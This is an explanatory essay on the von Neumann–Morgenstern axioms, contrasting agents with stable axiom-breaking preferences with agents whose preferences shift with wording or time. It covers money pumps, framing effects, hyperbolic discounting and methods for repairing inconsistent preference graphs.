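# Agents that break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agents whose preferences are inconsistent

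## The axioms, and two ways to fail them

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. It then weights the utilities of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and chooses the option with the highest total. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four conditions on preferences, now called the VNM axioms. They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four if and only if some assignment of utilities reproduces those preferences under this rule.

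An agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) can fall outside the theory in two ways. It may have one settled set of preferences that breaks an axiom, like someone who has thought hard about two careers and still neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Or it may have several sets of preferences that each satisfy the axioms but conflict with one another, like a saver who in January wants to save money in June but, when June comes, wants to spend it. In both cases no single utility function accounts for the agent's choices, but the causes differ, and so do the ways the agent can come to harm.

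### Preferences over lotteries

A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a known probability. A sure outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B.

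An agent satisfies *completeness* if it can compare any two lotteries, meaning that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for all A and B. Indifference counts as a comparison. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on when a reward signal can express an agent's goals, distinguishes a person who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana from one who has no preference at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example of an agent that fails the axiom. Kay ranks neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course above the other. She would welcome a seventh day at the beach, but adding it still doesn't make her prefer the holiday to the course, as it would if she were indifferent between them. She has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that a small improvement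 to one of them does not remove.

Whether anyone can fail completeness depends on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose, as in the "revealed preference" tradition in economics, the axiom holds automatically, because Kay must end up doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, Kay can fail completeness by having no judgement about how two options compare.

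*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 whose preferences over three contracts violate it. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case she gains prestige for only a little less money. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays a lot more.

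*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. An agent violates this axiom if it would like an extra $10 and would hate to die, but would turn down the $10 at any risk of death, however small. Many people describe themselves this way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

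*Independence* requires that a part shared by two lotteries not affect the choice between them. For all A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, an agent violates independence because it prefers an apple to a banana, yet would rather flip a coin for a banana or chocolate than for an apple or chocolate. The agent can't justify this by saying that bananas go well with chocolate, because it will never get both.

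An agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms is VNM-coherent.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Take a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, and suppose that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. If its preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M,

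L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢ u(oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(oᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to the outcome oᵢ. The theorem also runs the other way: if such a function exists, the preferences satisfy the axioms.

A holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the utilities come from. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so we can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. She is then offered a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with the equally good gamble, which turns the coin flip into a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The coin flip's expected utility is also 3/8 (½ × ¾ + ½ × 0). Every lottery reduces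 in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Since she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, by independence she must also prefer the gamble with the larger chance of Cardiff.

The converse, that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. The agent's preferences are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers. Continuity holds because any value between a low number and a high one is some weighted average of the two. Independence holds because if two lotteries share a component C with probability 1 − p, C adds the same amount to both expected utilities and cancels when they are compared.

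The utilities are unique only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The traveller's could just as well be 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, ¾ and 1, since any function a·u + b with a positive represents the same preferences. So we can't use these utilities to judge whether Cardiff is worth more to her than to somebody else with the same three numbers. One of them may be delighted to go there while the other would barely tolerate it.

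The theorem establishes only that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the expected value of some utility function u represents them. It does not prove that an agent must satisfy the axioms, or that an agent will lose anything by violating them. The function u can represent an agent's preferences even if the agent never calculates expected utilities and has nothing like u in its head. The theorem also does not limit what an agent prefers, so a VNM-coherent agent may want appalling things. It covers only options whose outcomes have given probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage later extended the approach to agents that have to rely on their own probability estimates, using a different and longer list of axioms.

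To conclude from the theorem that agents ought to maximize expected utility, one needs a further argument that breaking the axioms is a mistake. Gustafsson tries to provide one by showing that agents who break them can end up paying for what they could have kept for free. He says this works for every axiom except continuity, for which he shows only something close. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) maintains that a rational agent need not comply with expected utility theory, and this dispute over "coherence theorems" remains open.

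### One agent, or several in turn

Strictly speaking, a single preference relation cannot be inconsistent if it satisfies the axioms, because consistency requires nothing beyond the four conditions. But an agent can have several preference relations that each satisfy the axioms and still conflict with one another. It may have different relations for different wordings of a question, different moments of choice, or different occasions on which someone asks.

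Imagine an agent that holds $100 and must swap it for $50 for certain, $40 for certain, or a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Sometimes the offer describes how much of the $100 the agent will keep, and sometimes how much it will lose, but the final sums are the same.

| Pair on offer | Choice in the "keep" wording | Choice in the "lose" wording | Both wordings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or the coin flip | $50 | coin flip | each above the other |
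| $40 or the coin flip | $40 | coin flip | each above the other |
| $50 or $40 | $50 | $50 | $50 above $40 |

Each column of choices is consistent with the axioms on its own. If nothing has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the coin flip has utility ½. Utilities of 0.7 for $50 and 0.6 for $40 then reproduce all three choices in the "keep" wording, and utilities of 0.4 and 0.3 reproduce those in the "lose" wording. No single utility function can reproduce both columns, because the utility of $50 would have to be both above and below ½. Nor can the agent be indifferent between the coin flip and each of the two sure amounts, because transitivity would then make it indifferent between $50 and $40, and it prefers $50.

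So there are two kinds of agent to distinguish. An *axiom-breaking agent* has one stable set of preferences, or one stable rule of choice, that fails at least one axiom. Kay and the academic with her circle of contracts are both examples. An *inconsistent agent* has preferences that satisfy the axioms within each wording, moment or repetition, but no single utility function fits its preferences across different wordings, moments or repetitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same distinction in its entry on dynamic choice, which treats preferences that reverse as a reward comes near and preferences that are "stable but intransitive" as separate sources of trouble.

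The best-known models of the inconsistent agent split it into different agents at different times. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) starts from a model that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955, in which a person has a separate utility function for each period. If asked in advance, the person picks a larger reward in period 2 over a smaller one in period 1, but takes the smaller one when period 1 arrives. As Gul and Pesendorfer note, this makes the person's welfare awkward to judge, because there is now a separate agent at each point of decision. Adding up the periods' utilities would not obviously help, since each function has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

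### How to tell the two apart

Observers can't see an agent's preference relation directly, so they have to use its choices or answers to decide which kind of agent it is. They use three tests.

The *repeat test* is to ask the same question again, in other words or on another day. Kay will still decline to rank the beach against the painting course, and the academic will still express the same circular preferences, while the agent in the table changes its answer with the wording. But an ordinary agent may also change its answers occasionally through carelessness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that machine learning researchers usually allow for this by assuming that the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With β at zero the choice is random, and as β grows the agent comes closer to picking the best option every time. With β at 10, an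 agent facing options worth 0.6 and 0.5 picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time. This is a *single-utility noise model*, in which the agent has one utility function throughout but will eventually contradict itself because of independent random error. An observer should therefore look for answers that change systematically with the wording or the date, since independent error would not produce that pattern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count framing effects, in which the description of a choice alters the answer, among people's systematic departures from the theory, which this sort of noise does not explain.

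In the *one-relation test*, the observer asks whether a single relation could have generated all the choices, even a relation that breaks an axiom. The academic passes because three strict preferences in a circle account for everything she does. In the *reflection test*, the observer shows the agent the axiom and which of its choices conflict, then asks whether it wants to change one. If it stands by them all, that is some evidence that they come from a rule it accepts. If it backs down, the choices look more like mistakes or effects of the wording. Many people stand by their choices in the Allais paradox, which break independence. They avoid a small extra chance of winning nothing when the alternative is a sure prize, but accept the same extra chance when they would probably win nothing anyway. Experimenters have since shown people their own violations to see how many stand by them.

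The tests can disagree, as they do for the agent in the table. It is inconsistent on the repeat test. But if it has no real preference between the coin flip and either sure sum, and lets the wording settle those choices, then a single preference relation covers all six choices. That relation ranks $50 above $40 and has a gap between each sum and the coin flip, so the agent is an incomplete one of Kay's sort. To tell whether the agent's preferences are inconsistent or only incomplete, we would have to find out whether it would pay for its choice in each wording. If it would pay a dollar to get the $50 in one wording and a dollar to get the coin flip in the other, its preferences conflict.

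Gul and Pesendorfer describe a case in which the observer cannot settle the matter even that way. A consumer buys an illiquid asset, which forces low spending in period 1 and pays out in period 2. Had she bought a liquid asset instead, she would have spent heavily in period 1. On Strotz's reading, she wants beforehand to spend little in period 1, but wants to spend heavily when it arrives. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading, she has the same complete and transitive ranking in every period: the illiquid asset with low spending first, the liquid asset with high spending second, and the liquid asset with low spending last. On this view, money within reach tempts her, and resisting it is worse for her than giving in. Both readings fit everything she does, but only Strotz's makes her inconsistent.

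The second reading relies on a finer description of the outcomes, in which low spending with temptation at hand is a different outcome from low spending without it. Independence no longer rules out the Allais choices either if the disappointing outcome is described as "nothing, when I could have had a sure prize". But any preferences can be made coherent this way. Even the agent in the table becomes VNM-coherent if $50 kept and $50 left after a loss count as two different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two reactions to this problem. Some theorists restrict the distinctions an agent may draw, either to those that give a simple overall account of its preferences or to those that it could reasonably care about. Others stop treating the theory as a standard that agents pass or fail, and use it to organise a description of what agents want. An observer can learn much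 from the one-relation test only on the first view.

The reflection test can give a different result from both of the others. A person might have cyclic preferences like the academic's for years, giving the same answers every time, and then abandon them within a minute of learning what transitivity is.

### Choosing through a sequence

Most arguments about whether these failures matter rely on a series of choices. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's story, the academic starts with the contract for a full professorship. The dean, who knows her preferences, charges her $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship. She makes each swap gladly and ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

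Gustafsson sets two conditions for using such a story as an argument against someone's preferences. The agent must know in advance which offers are coming, because losing to a better-informed dealer is not a sign of irrationality, and its preferences must stay the same throughout. An inconsistent agent can lose money in much the same way. A dealer could charge the agent in the table a dollar to swap the coin flip for the $50 under one wording, then another dollar to swap back under the other. But the agent's preferences change between those trades, so by Gustafsson's conditions the loss is not an argument against any axiom.

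How well an agent does over a sequence of choices depends on both its preferences and how it deals with its own future choices. The usual example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens on his way home to Ithaca.

```
Before sailing
 ├─ has the crew tie him to the mast ──> home, with some humiliation
 └─ sails free
      └─ Within earshot of the sirens
           ├─ stays ────────> on the island for good
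           └─ sails on ─────> home, with no humiliation
```

Before he leaves, Ulysses would most like to sail home untied, but he would rather be tied to the mast than stay on the Sirens' island. Once he hears the Sirens sing, he will want to stay.

A *naive chooser* follows its present preferences at each step without predicting its later choices. Naive Ulysses sees that the best plan is to sail free and then sail on, sets out on it, and never leaves the island. (Gustafsson uses "naive" only for agents that compare the available plans like this, and calls an agent that treats each choice as its last "myopic".) A *sophisticated chooser* predicts its later choices and picks the best option given them, reasoning backwards from the last step. Sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he will stay on the island if he is free to, which leaves him only the mast or the island, so he asks to be tied to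 the mast. Foresight would have helped the academic too. If she had known about all three offers, she would have seen that going past the first exchange led back to the full professorship at a cost of $60, and she would have stopped at the assistant post. Gustafsson gives other sequences that exploit agents who look ahead.

A *resolute chooser* makes a plan and keeps to it even if it later prefers to depart from it. A resolute Ulysses sails untied, hears the song, wants to stay and sails on. He gets the best result of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences seems to contradict the notion of a preference, and that if he cares about keeping to his plans, his ranking of the outcomes should already reflect that. It adds that defenders of the approach have in mind agents with stable preferences that break independence, not people like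 Ulysses, whose attitudes change along the way.

The fruit eater from earlier is such an agent. Suppose a coin flip will give it chocolate on tails and a choice between an apple and a banana on heads. Before the flip, it plans to take the banana, since it ranks banana-or-chocolate above apple-or-chocolate. If the coin lands heads, chocolate is no longer possible and it prefers the apple, even though its preferences over lotteries have not changed. If it can pay a little before the flip to have the apple removed, its decision tree has the same shape as the one Ulysses faces. The naive agent keeps its money and takes the apple, the sophisticated agent pays, and the resolute agent keeps its money and eats the banana.

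Taking the banana breaks a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, on which whether an option is rational at some point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. The agent can no longer reach the chocolate. The economist Peter Hammond used cases like this one to argue for the axioms. He showed that, among sophisticated choosers, only an expected-utility maximiser can always plan to follow whichever path looks best at the start. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, who defend preferences that break independence, reply that a rational agent need not be a sophisticated chooser.

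## An agent whose preferences change with wording and time

An agent with present bias gives extra weight to whatever it can have now. Suppose an agent counts an immediate reward at full value and any later reward at half value, whether it comes tomorrow or next year. It must choose between $10 on day 10 and $15 on day 11. On day 0 both rewards are in the future, so it compares 5 with 7.5 and prefers to wait for the $15. On day 10 the smaller reward is immediate, so it compares 10 with 7.5 and prefers the $10.

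On each day the agent satisfies all four axioms. On day 0 its utilities are 5 for the $10 and 7.5 for the $15, and it ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it is indifferent between the $10 for certain and a two-in-three chance of the $15. On day 10 it prefers the $10 even to a certain $15. No single utility function fits both days, because it would have to rank each reward above the other.

The halving rule simplifies hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience that divides the value of a reward i days away by 1 + ki, where k measures how impatient the agent is. With k at 1, the two rewards are worth about 0.91 and 1.25 on day 0, so the agent prefers to wait. On day 9 they are worth 5 each, and on day 10 they are worth 10 and 7.5, as under the halving rule, so the agent now prefers the $10. An agent that discounts exponentially multiplies a reward's value by the same factor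 for every day of delay. If the factor is 0.9, the $15 is worth 1.35 times as much as the $10 on every day from day 0 to day 10. Such an agent may be very impatient, but it never changes its mind. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav's study of how to repair inconsistent preferences, cites experiments that found hyperbolic discounting in people and pigeons.

Suppose the agent starts with a claim to the $10. On day 0 a dealer offers to exchange it for a claim to the $15 for a $1 fee. On day 10 the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for another $1.

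The naive chooser values the first exchange at 2.5, so it pays the dollar, intending to wait. On day 10 it would rather have $10 less the fee than wait for the $15, so it pays again. It has now paid $2 to end up with the $10 it could have kept for free.

The sophisticated chooser foresees on day 0 that it would later reverse the first exchange. Making that exchange would therefore cost it $1 now and bring it $9 on day 10, which together are worth 3.5 to it. It declines, because its original claim is worth 5. If the dealer also sells, for $1, a lock that rules out the second exchange, the agent buys the lock and makes the first exchange, because the $15 is then worth 7.5 less $2 in fees, or 5.5.

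| Chooser | Day 0 | Day 10 | Total after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pays $1 to exchange | pays $1 to change back | $8 |
| Sophisticated, no lock on sale | declines | takes the $10 | $10 |
| Sophisticated, lock on sale | pays $1 to exchange and $1 for the lock | cannot change back | $13 |
| Resolute | pays $1 to exchange | refuses to change back | $14 |

An agent with stable preferences that wanted the $15 would have no use for the lock. The sophisticated chooser would pay up to $1.50 for it. Foresight saves the sophisticated chooser from the naive chooser's loss, but the dealer can still make money by selling it the lock.

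### The same choice in other words

The wording of a choice can change an agent's preference, just as the date can. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

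| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do: 78% |

The programmes are the same in both rows. Each student saw only one wording, so none of them gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently with the other wording.

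Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the last. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure programme, while 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. Each typical answer fits some utility function for the number of survivors, but no single function fits both. If no survivors has utility 0 and 600 survivors has utility 1, then 200 survivors must have a utility above 1/3 to fit the first answer and below 1/3 to fit the second.

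The axioms don't cover wording, because they apply to lotteries, which consist only of outcomes and probabilities. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) define "invariance" as the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They note that theorists consider this principle so basic that they assume it without listing it as an axiom.

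Wording changes experts' preferences too. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of every 100 patients, 90 survive surgery and all survive radiation, but fewer are alive five years after radiation than after surgery. Only 18 per cent of people chose radiation when they read survival figures. The share was markedly higher when the same results were given as deaths, and the difference was at least as large for experienced physicians as for patients.

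A person's reference point can also shift without any change in wording. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a gambler who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. He can see the bet as a chance to win $140 at the risk of losing $10, or as a chance to win back his losses at the risk of finishing the day down $150. People who take the second view should accept bets that they would normally refuse, and long shots are most popular on the last race of the day.

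### Random error

An agent may also contradict itself when the wording and the date stay the same. If an agent follows the single-utility noise model, with β at 10 as before, and chooses twice between options worth 0.6 and 0.5, its two answers will differ about 39 per cent of the time. With a third option worth 0.4, error alone will make its three pairwise choices form a cycle about once in every eight rounds. Telling a noisy agent from one with cyclic preferences therefore requires special tests.

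This agent can lose money too. Suppose it holds one of the first two options, and a dealer repeatedly offers to exchange it for the other at a fee too small to affect the agent's choice. The agent will accept about 39 offers in every 100, and most of these exchanges will only undo an earlier one. But it rarely errs when more is at stake. If one option is better by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent picks the worse one less than once in a hundred choices. The naive present-biased agent, by contrast, gives up $15 for $10 every time.

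Random error can't explain the answers to the 600-lives problem. With random error alone, two groups of this size would typically differ by about six percentage points, but they differed by fifty. Tversky and Kahneman call people's departures from the theory "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

### Losses, bad plans and unpredictability

Whoever controls the timing or presentation of an offer can profit from an inconsistent agent. The dealer who came back on day 10 used timing. Tversky and Kahneman showed the effect of presentation by asking 150 people to make two decisions at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

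Seventy-three per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined bets to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. A version of the original problem with real payoffs produced much the same pattern of choices. Anyone who paid out these bets could save $10 on each customer by offering the two decisions separately.

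The agent can also defeat its own plans without a dealer. Suppose an evening out gives it 3 units of value that night and takes away 4 the next day. The halving agent counts tomorrow's loss as 2, so it goes out every night of the week. From the second day on, it loses 4 from the night before and gains 3 from the night ahead. Even on the first night, it would rather stay home all week than go out every night, because the week of outings gives it 3 now and a net loss of 10 later, which it counts as 5, for a total of −2. But going out tonight is the better choice whatever it does on the other nights, so predicting its own behaviour doesn't help. The economists Caillaud and Jullien, whose work niplav cites, model an agent like this as a group of subagents whose separate choices leave them all worse off than they could have been.

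It is also hard for others to predict what the agent will do, since they need to know when someone will make the offer and how they will word it. Working out what the agent wants is even harder. niplav cites a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that an observer cannot, in general, learn an irrational agent's preferences from its actions, because any action fits both a preference for it and a bias towards it. An agent that takes the $10 on day 10 may want the money early, or it may want the $15 and fail to wait for it. The observer therefore has to assume something about the bias. Evans and colleagues assumed that software agents discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs, and inferred preferences similar to those that people attributed to the agents.

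### Repairing the agent

An AI assistant working for a gambling addict might notice that her preferences lead her to lose money at the casino, although she otherwise cares about money. niplav uses this example to explain why one might want to correct someone's preferences before acting on them, and proposes a method that changes them as little as possible.

It starts with a graph with a point for each option and an arrow from A to B if the agent prefers A to B. If two options have no arrow between them, the agent can't compare them, and if they have an arrow in each direction, it is indifferent. A consistent graph has exactly one arrow between any two options and no cycles, so it ranks the options from best to worst without ties. The distance between the agent's graph and a ranking is the number of arrows one must add or delete to turn the graph into the ranking, so reversing an arrow counts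 as two edits. The simplest algorithm checks every ranking and keeps those at the smallest distance. niplav proves that deleting the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle and then filling in the missing comparisons gives the same rankings.

This does not determine which of the two rewards the present-biased agent prefers. Its preferences from day 0 and day 10 together put an arrow in each direction between the rewards, and deleting either arrow takes one edit. Deleting one makes the agent patient, and deleting the other makes it impatient. The graph also makes the agent look indifferent, although on either day it would pay up to $2.50 to get the reward it prefers that day.

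The earlier agent chose between $50, $40 and a coin flip in a "keep" wording and a "lose" wording. Three repairs to its preferences tie at two edits each. The first ranks the coin flip last, as the agent does in the "keep" wording, and the second ranks it first, as the agent does in the "lose" wording. The third ranks $50 first, the coin flip second and $40 last, which the agent does in neither wording.

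Such ties are common. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* counts the best repairs for every possible preference graph with up to five options. The share of graphs with a single best repair falls from 28 per cent with three options to 9.9 per cent with five, while the average number of best repairs rises from 2.6 to 9.4. These figures treat all graphs as equally likely, but real agents surely have some preference graphs more often than others. If an agent has no preferences among five options, all 120 rankings tie.

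So someone has to choose among the repairs. niplav suggests treating the tied rankings as votes, or as rival moral theories, and combining them with rules already developed for that purpose. One such rule, the Borda count, gives an option one point for each option below it in each ranking. In the three-option case, $50 gets five points, the coin flip three and $40 one. That order is the ranking that matches neither wording. For the two dated rewards, the Borda count produces another tie.

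One could break that tie by counting the days on which the agent holds each preference. The halving agent prefers to wait on each of days 0 to 9 and changes its mind only on day 10, so the count favours patience by ten to one. But it isn't obvious that each day should count equally, and perhaps the day on which the agent can take the money should count for more. As niplav acknowledges in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the right repair depends on how one measures distance.

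The method can also overturn a preference that seems clear. Suppose that an agent prefers D to C, prefers C to both A and B, and prefers both A and B to D. These preferences form two cycles, both of which include the preference for D over C. The smallest repair therefore reverses that preference and ranks C first and D last. A method could avoid this by preserving every largest consistent part of the agent's preferences in at least one repaired ranking, but niplav proves that the number of rankings can then grow exponentially with the number of options. Minimal editing does preserve broader divisions, so if the agent prefers everything in one group to everything in another, every repair will as well.

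Finding the smallest repair is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large set of options. niplav's faster alternative, based on the HodgeRank algorithm, gives each option a score and makes the differences between scores fit the arrows as closely as possible. It always produces a single ranking, which may include ties. It makes the present-biased agent indifferent between the two rewards and gives the three-option agent the same ranking as the Borda count did.

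Neither method can repair preferences over lotteries in general. Arrows between outcomes can't represent the Allais choices, which depend on the probabilities, even if each arrow has a number for the strength of the preference. One could instead record the agent's preference between every two lotteries, but there are infinitely many lotteries, and niplav found no way to repair preferences in that form.

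Random error is easier to deal with, because an observer can repeat each question and take the majority answer. niplav also cites Kirchner, who trained a neural network that recovered an ordering even when 10 per cent of the comparisons were noise. Repetition doesn't help with present bias or framing, since the agent will give the same conflicting answers again.

### Whether framing effects are errors

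Some agents whose choices change with the wording may not need correcting. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that psychologists have been too quick to infer irrationality from framing effects. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive, one option will usually be best, since exact indifference is unlikely. In that case, if she picks different options under two wordings, at least one of her choices is not the best available. But if her preferences are incomplete, there may be two options that she can't rank against each other, with nothing better than either. She can then choose between them based on the wording without making an error.

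A person's preferences might be incomplete for two reasons. First, her values may be imprecise. She might consider one quality of a product between two and three times as important as another, without having an exact figure in mind. She can then rank a product that scores 5 on both qualities above one that scores 4 on the first and 6 on the second, but she can't rank it against one that scores 4 and 7.5. Second, her values may conflict, as they do for Sartre's student, who feels he ought to join the fight against the Nazis and also ought to stay with his mother.

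A second argument, which doesn't depend on incompleteness, is that a speaker's choice of words can carry information. In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each held the same amount. When the experimenters asked for the "half-empty" cup, people were more likely to hand over the one that had been full. A patient who hears about a treatment's survival rate may likewise infer that the rate is better than usual, and if so she has changed her beliefs, not her preferences. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that this explains choices like the 600-lives problem, where both programmes get the same wording, so they rely on incompleteness to explain those.

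In one study, people answered both versions of a slightly modified 600-lives problem. Of the 53 per cent who passed a comprehension question, 71 per cent chose the sure programme in the "saved" wording and 55 per cent in the "die" wording. About a fifth of them changed their answer between versions. On a scale from −3 to 3 for how reasonable it was to respond differently, those who had changed gave an average of 1.3 and the others 0.1. Giving them arguments on each side made almost no difference. These results cast doubt on Kahneman and Tversky's claim that people who show the effect wish they didn't.

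It is weaker evidence that their preferences are incomplete. People might call both answers reasonable because they have a preferential gap, or because they strongly prefer the sure programme in one wording and the gamble in the other and see nothing wrong with that. They might also be indifferent, since both programmes save 200 people on average. To tell these explanations apart, one could have the sure programme save 210 people instead. Anyone who had been indifferent should now choose it in both wordings. People with a gap and people whose preferences reverse might both still follow the wording, but only those whose preferences reverse should be willing to pay for their choice in each wording. The present-biased agent pays on both days, so by this test it has reversing preferences rather than a gap. Incompleteness alone also can't explain why people lean towards the sure programme in one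 wording and the gamble in the other, since a gap would permit the opposite pattern too.

Choices that are harmless individually can together leave a person worse off, as happened to the people who lost $10 by taking the sure gain and the risky loss. McKenzie and colleagues concede that choosing a combination that is worse whatever happens is an error, even for someone with incomplete preferences. They doubt that such carefully balanced pairs of choices often arise outside the laboratory, and suggest that people protect themselves by sticking to arbitrary choices once they have made them. This protects a person who remembers her earlier choices and sees how the new one relates to them. But Tversky and Kahneman's respondents saw both decisions together and were told to look at both before choosing, and most still took the worse pair.

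## An agent whose preferences run in a circle

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives the same three answers every time, breaks the axioms, like the academic, but is not inconsistent, though most people would call her preferences incoherent. An agent whose ranking changes from day to day can also give those three answers. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that "inconsistent preference" can mean either a circular ranking or a changing one, and argue that researchers have often mistaken the second for the first.

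Gustafsson gives an example of a stable circle. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She has a sensible reason for each preference, but no utility function fits all three, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

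### The penny pump

Suppose she holds A. A dealer offers to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A at a fee of one penny. She likes each trade and ends up with A and a penny less. After a hundred rounds she has lost a dollar. The pump works only if she prefers A to B by enough to pay the fee. If a penny is too much, the dealer can charge less, since Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up something for it.

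As with the academic and the dean, the money pump fails if she knows which trades she will be offered, because she then makes the first trade and stops at C.

Gustafsson's answer is to put the fee first:

```
Holds A
 ├─ Offer 1: pays a penny, and the dealing ends ──> A less a penny
 └─ refuses
      ├─ Offer 2: swaps A for B ──> B
      └─ refuses
           ├─ Offer 3: swaps A for C ──> C
           └─ refuses ──> A
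```

Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less a penny and B, so she pays the penny. She has paid for the cup she already held, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. She pays to avoid the choices she would otherwise make later, as the present-biased agent did when buying the lock.

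Gustafsson prefers this version to one in which the dealer repeats rejected offers. In that version, the agent has to trust her own later rationality even after she has made an irrational choice, and it's hard to see why she should. In this one, the rational choice ends the dealing at once, so Gustafsson can argue by contradiction. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without making a mistake. She would take C there, so refusing B at the second offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Likewise, if she could reach the second offer without making a mistake, she would take B there, so refusing to pay the penny would have been a mistake.

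The argument needs several assumptions:

- She knows all three offers in advance, and her preferences stay the same throughout.
- At each offer she considers only the outcomes still within reach and predicts her later choices. She trusts herself to choose rationally as long as she has made no mistake so far.
- If she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it at some small cost.
- It is irrational to pay a dealer knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
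- Preferences that would force an irrational choice in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.
- Someone could actually make her these offers in this order.
- She may not treat "A" and "A when I could have kept my penny" as different outcomes unless it is rational to care about the difference.

A resolute chooser rejects the second assumption, because she can plan to refuse every offer and then keep to the plan. Other defenders of circular preferences propose that an agent should avoid any step that might lead to an outcome she would never pick from the full list. Since nobody would pick A less a penny when A is on the list, an agent who follows this rule refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the argument by contradiction applies to this agent too, and he builds another money pump out of gambles to exploit her.

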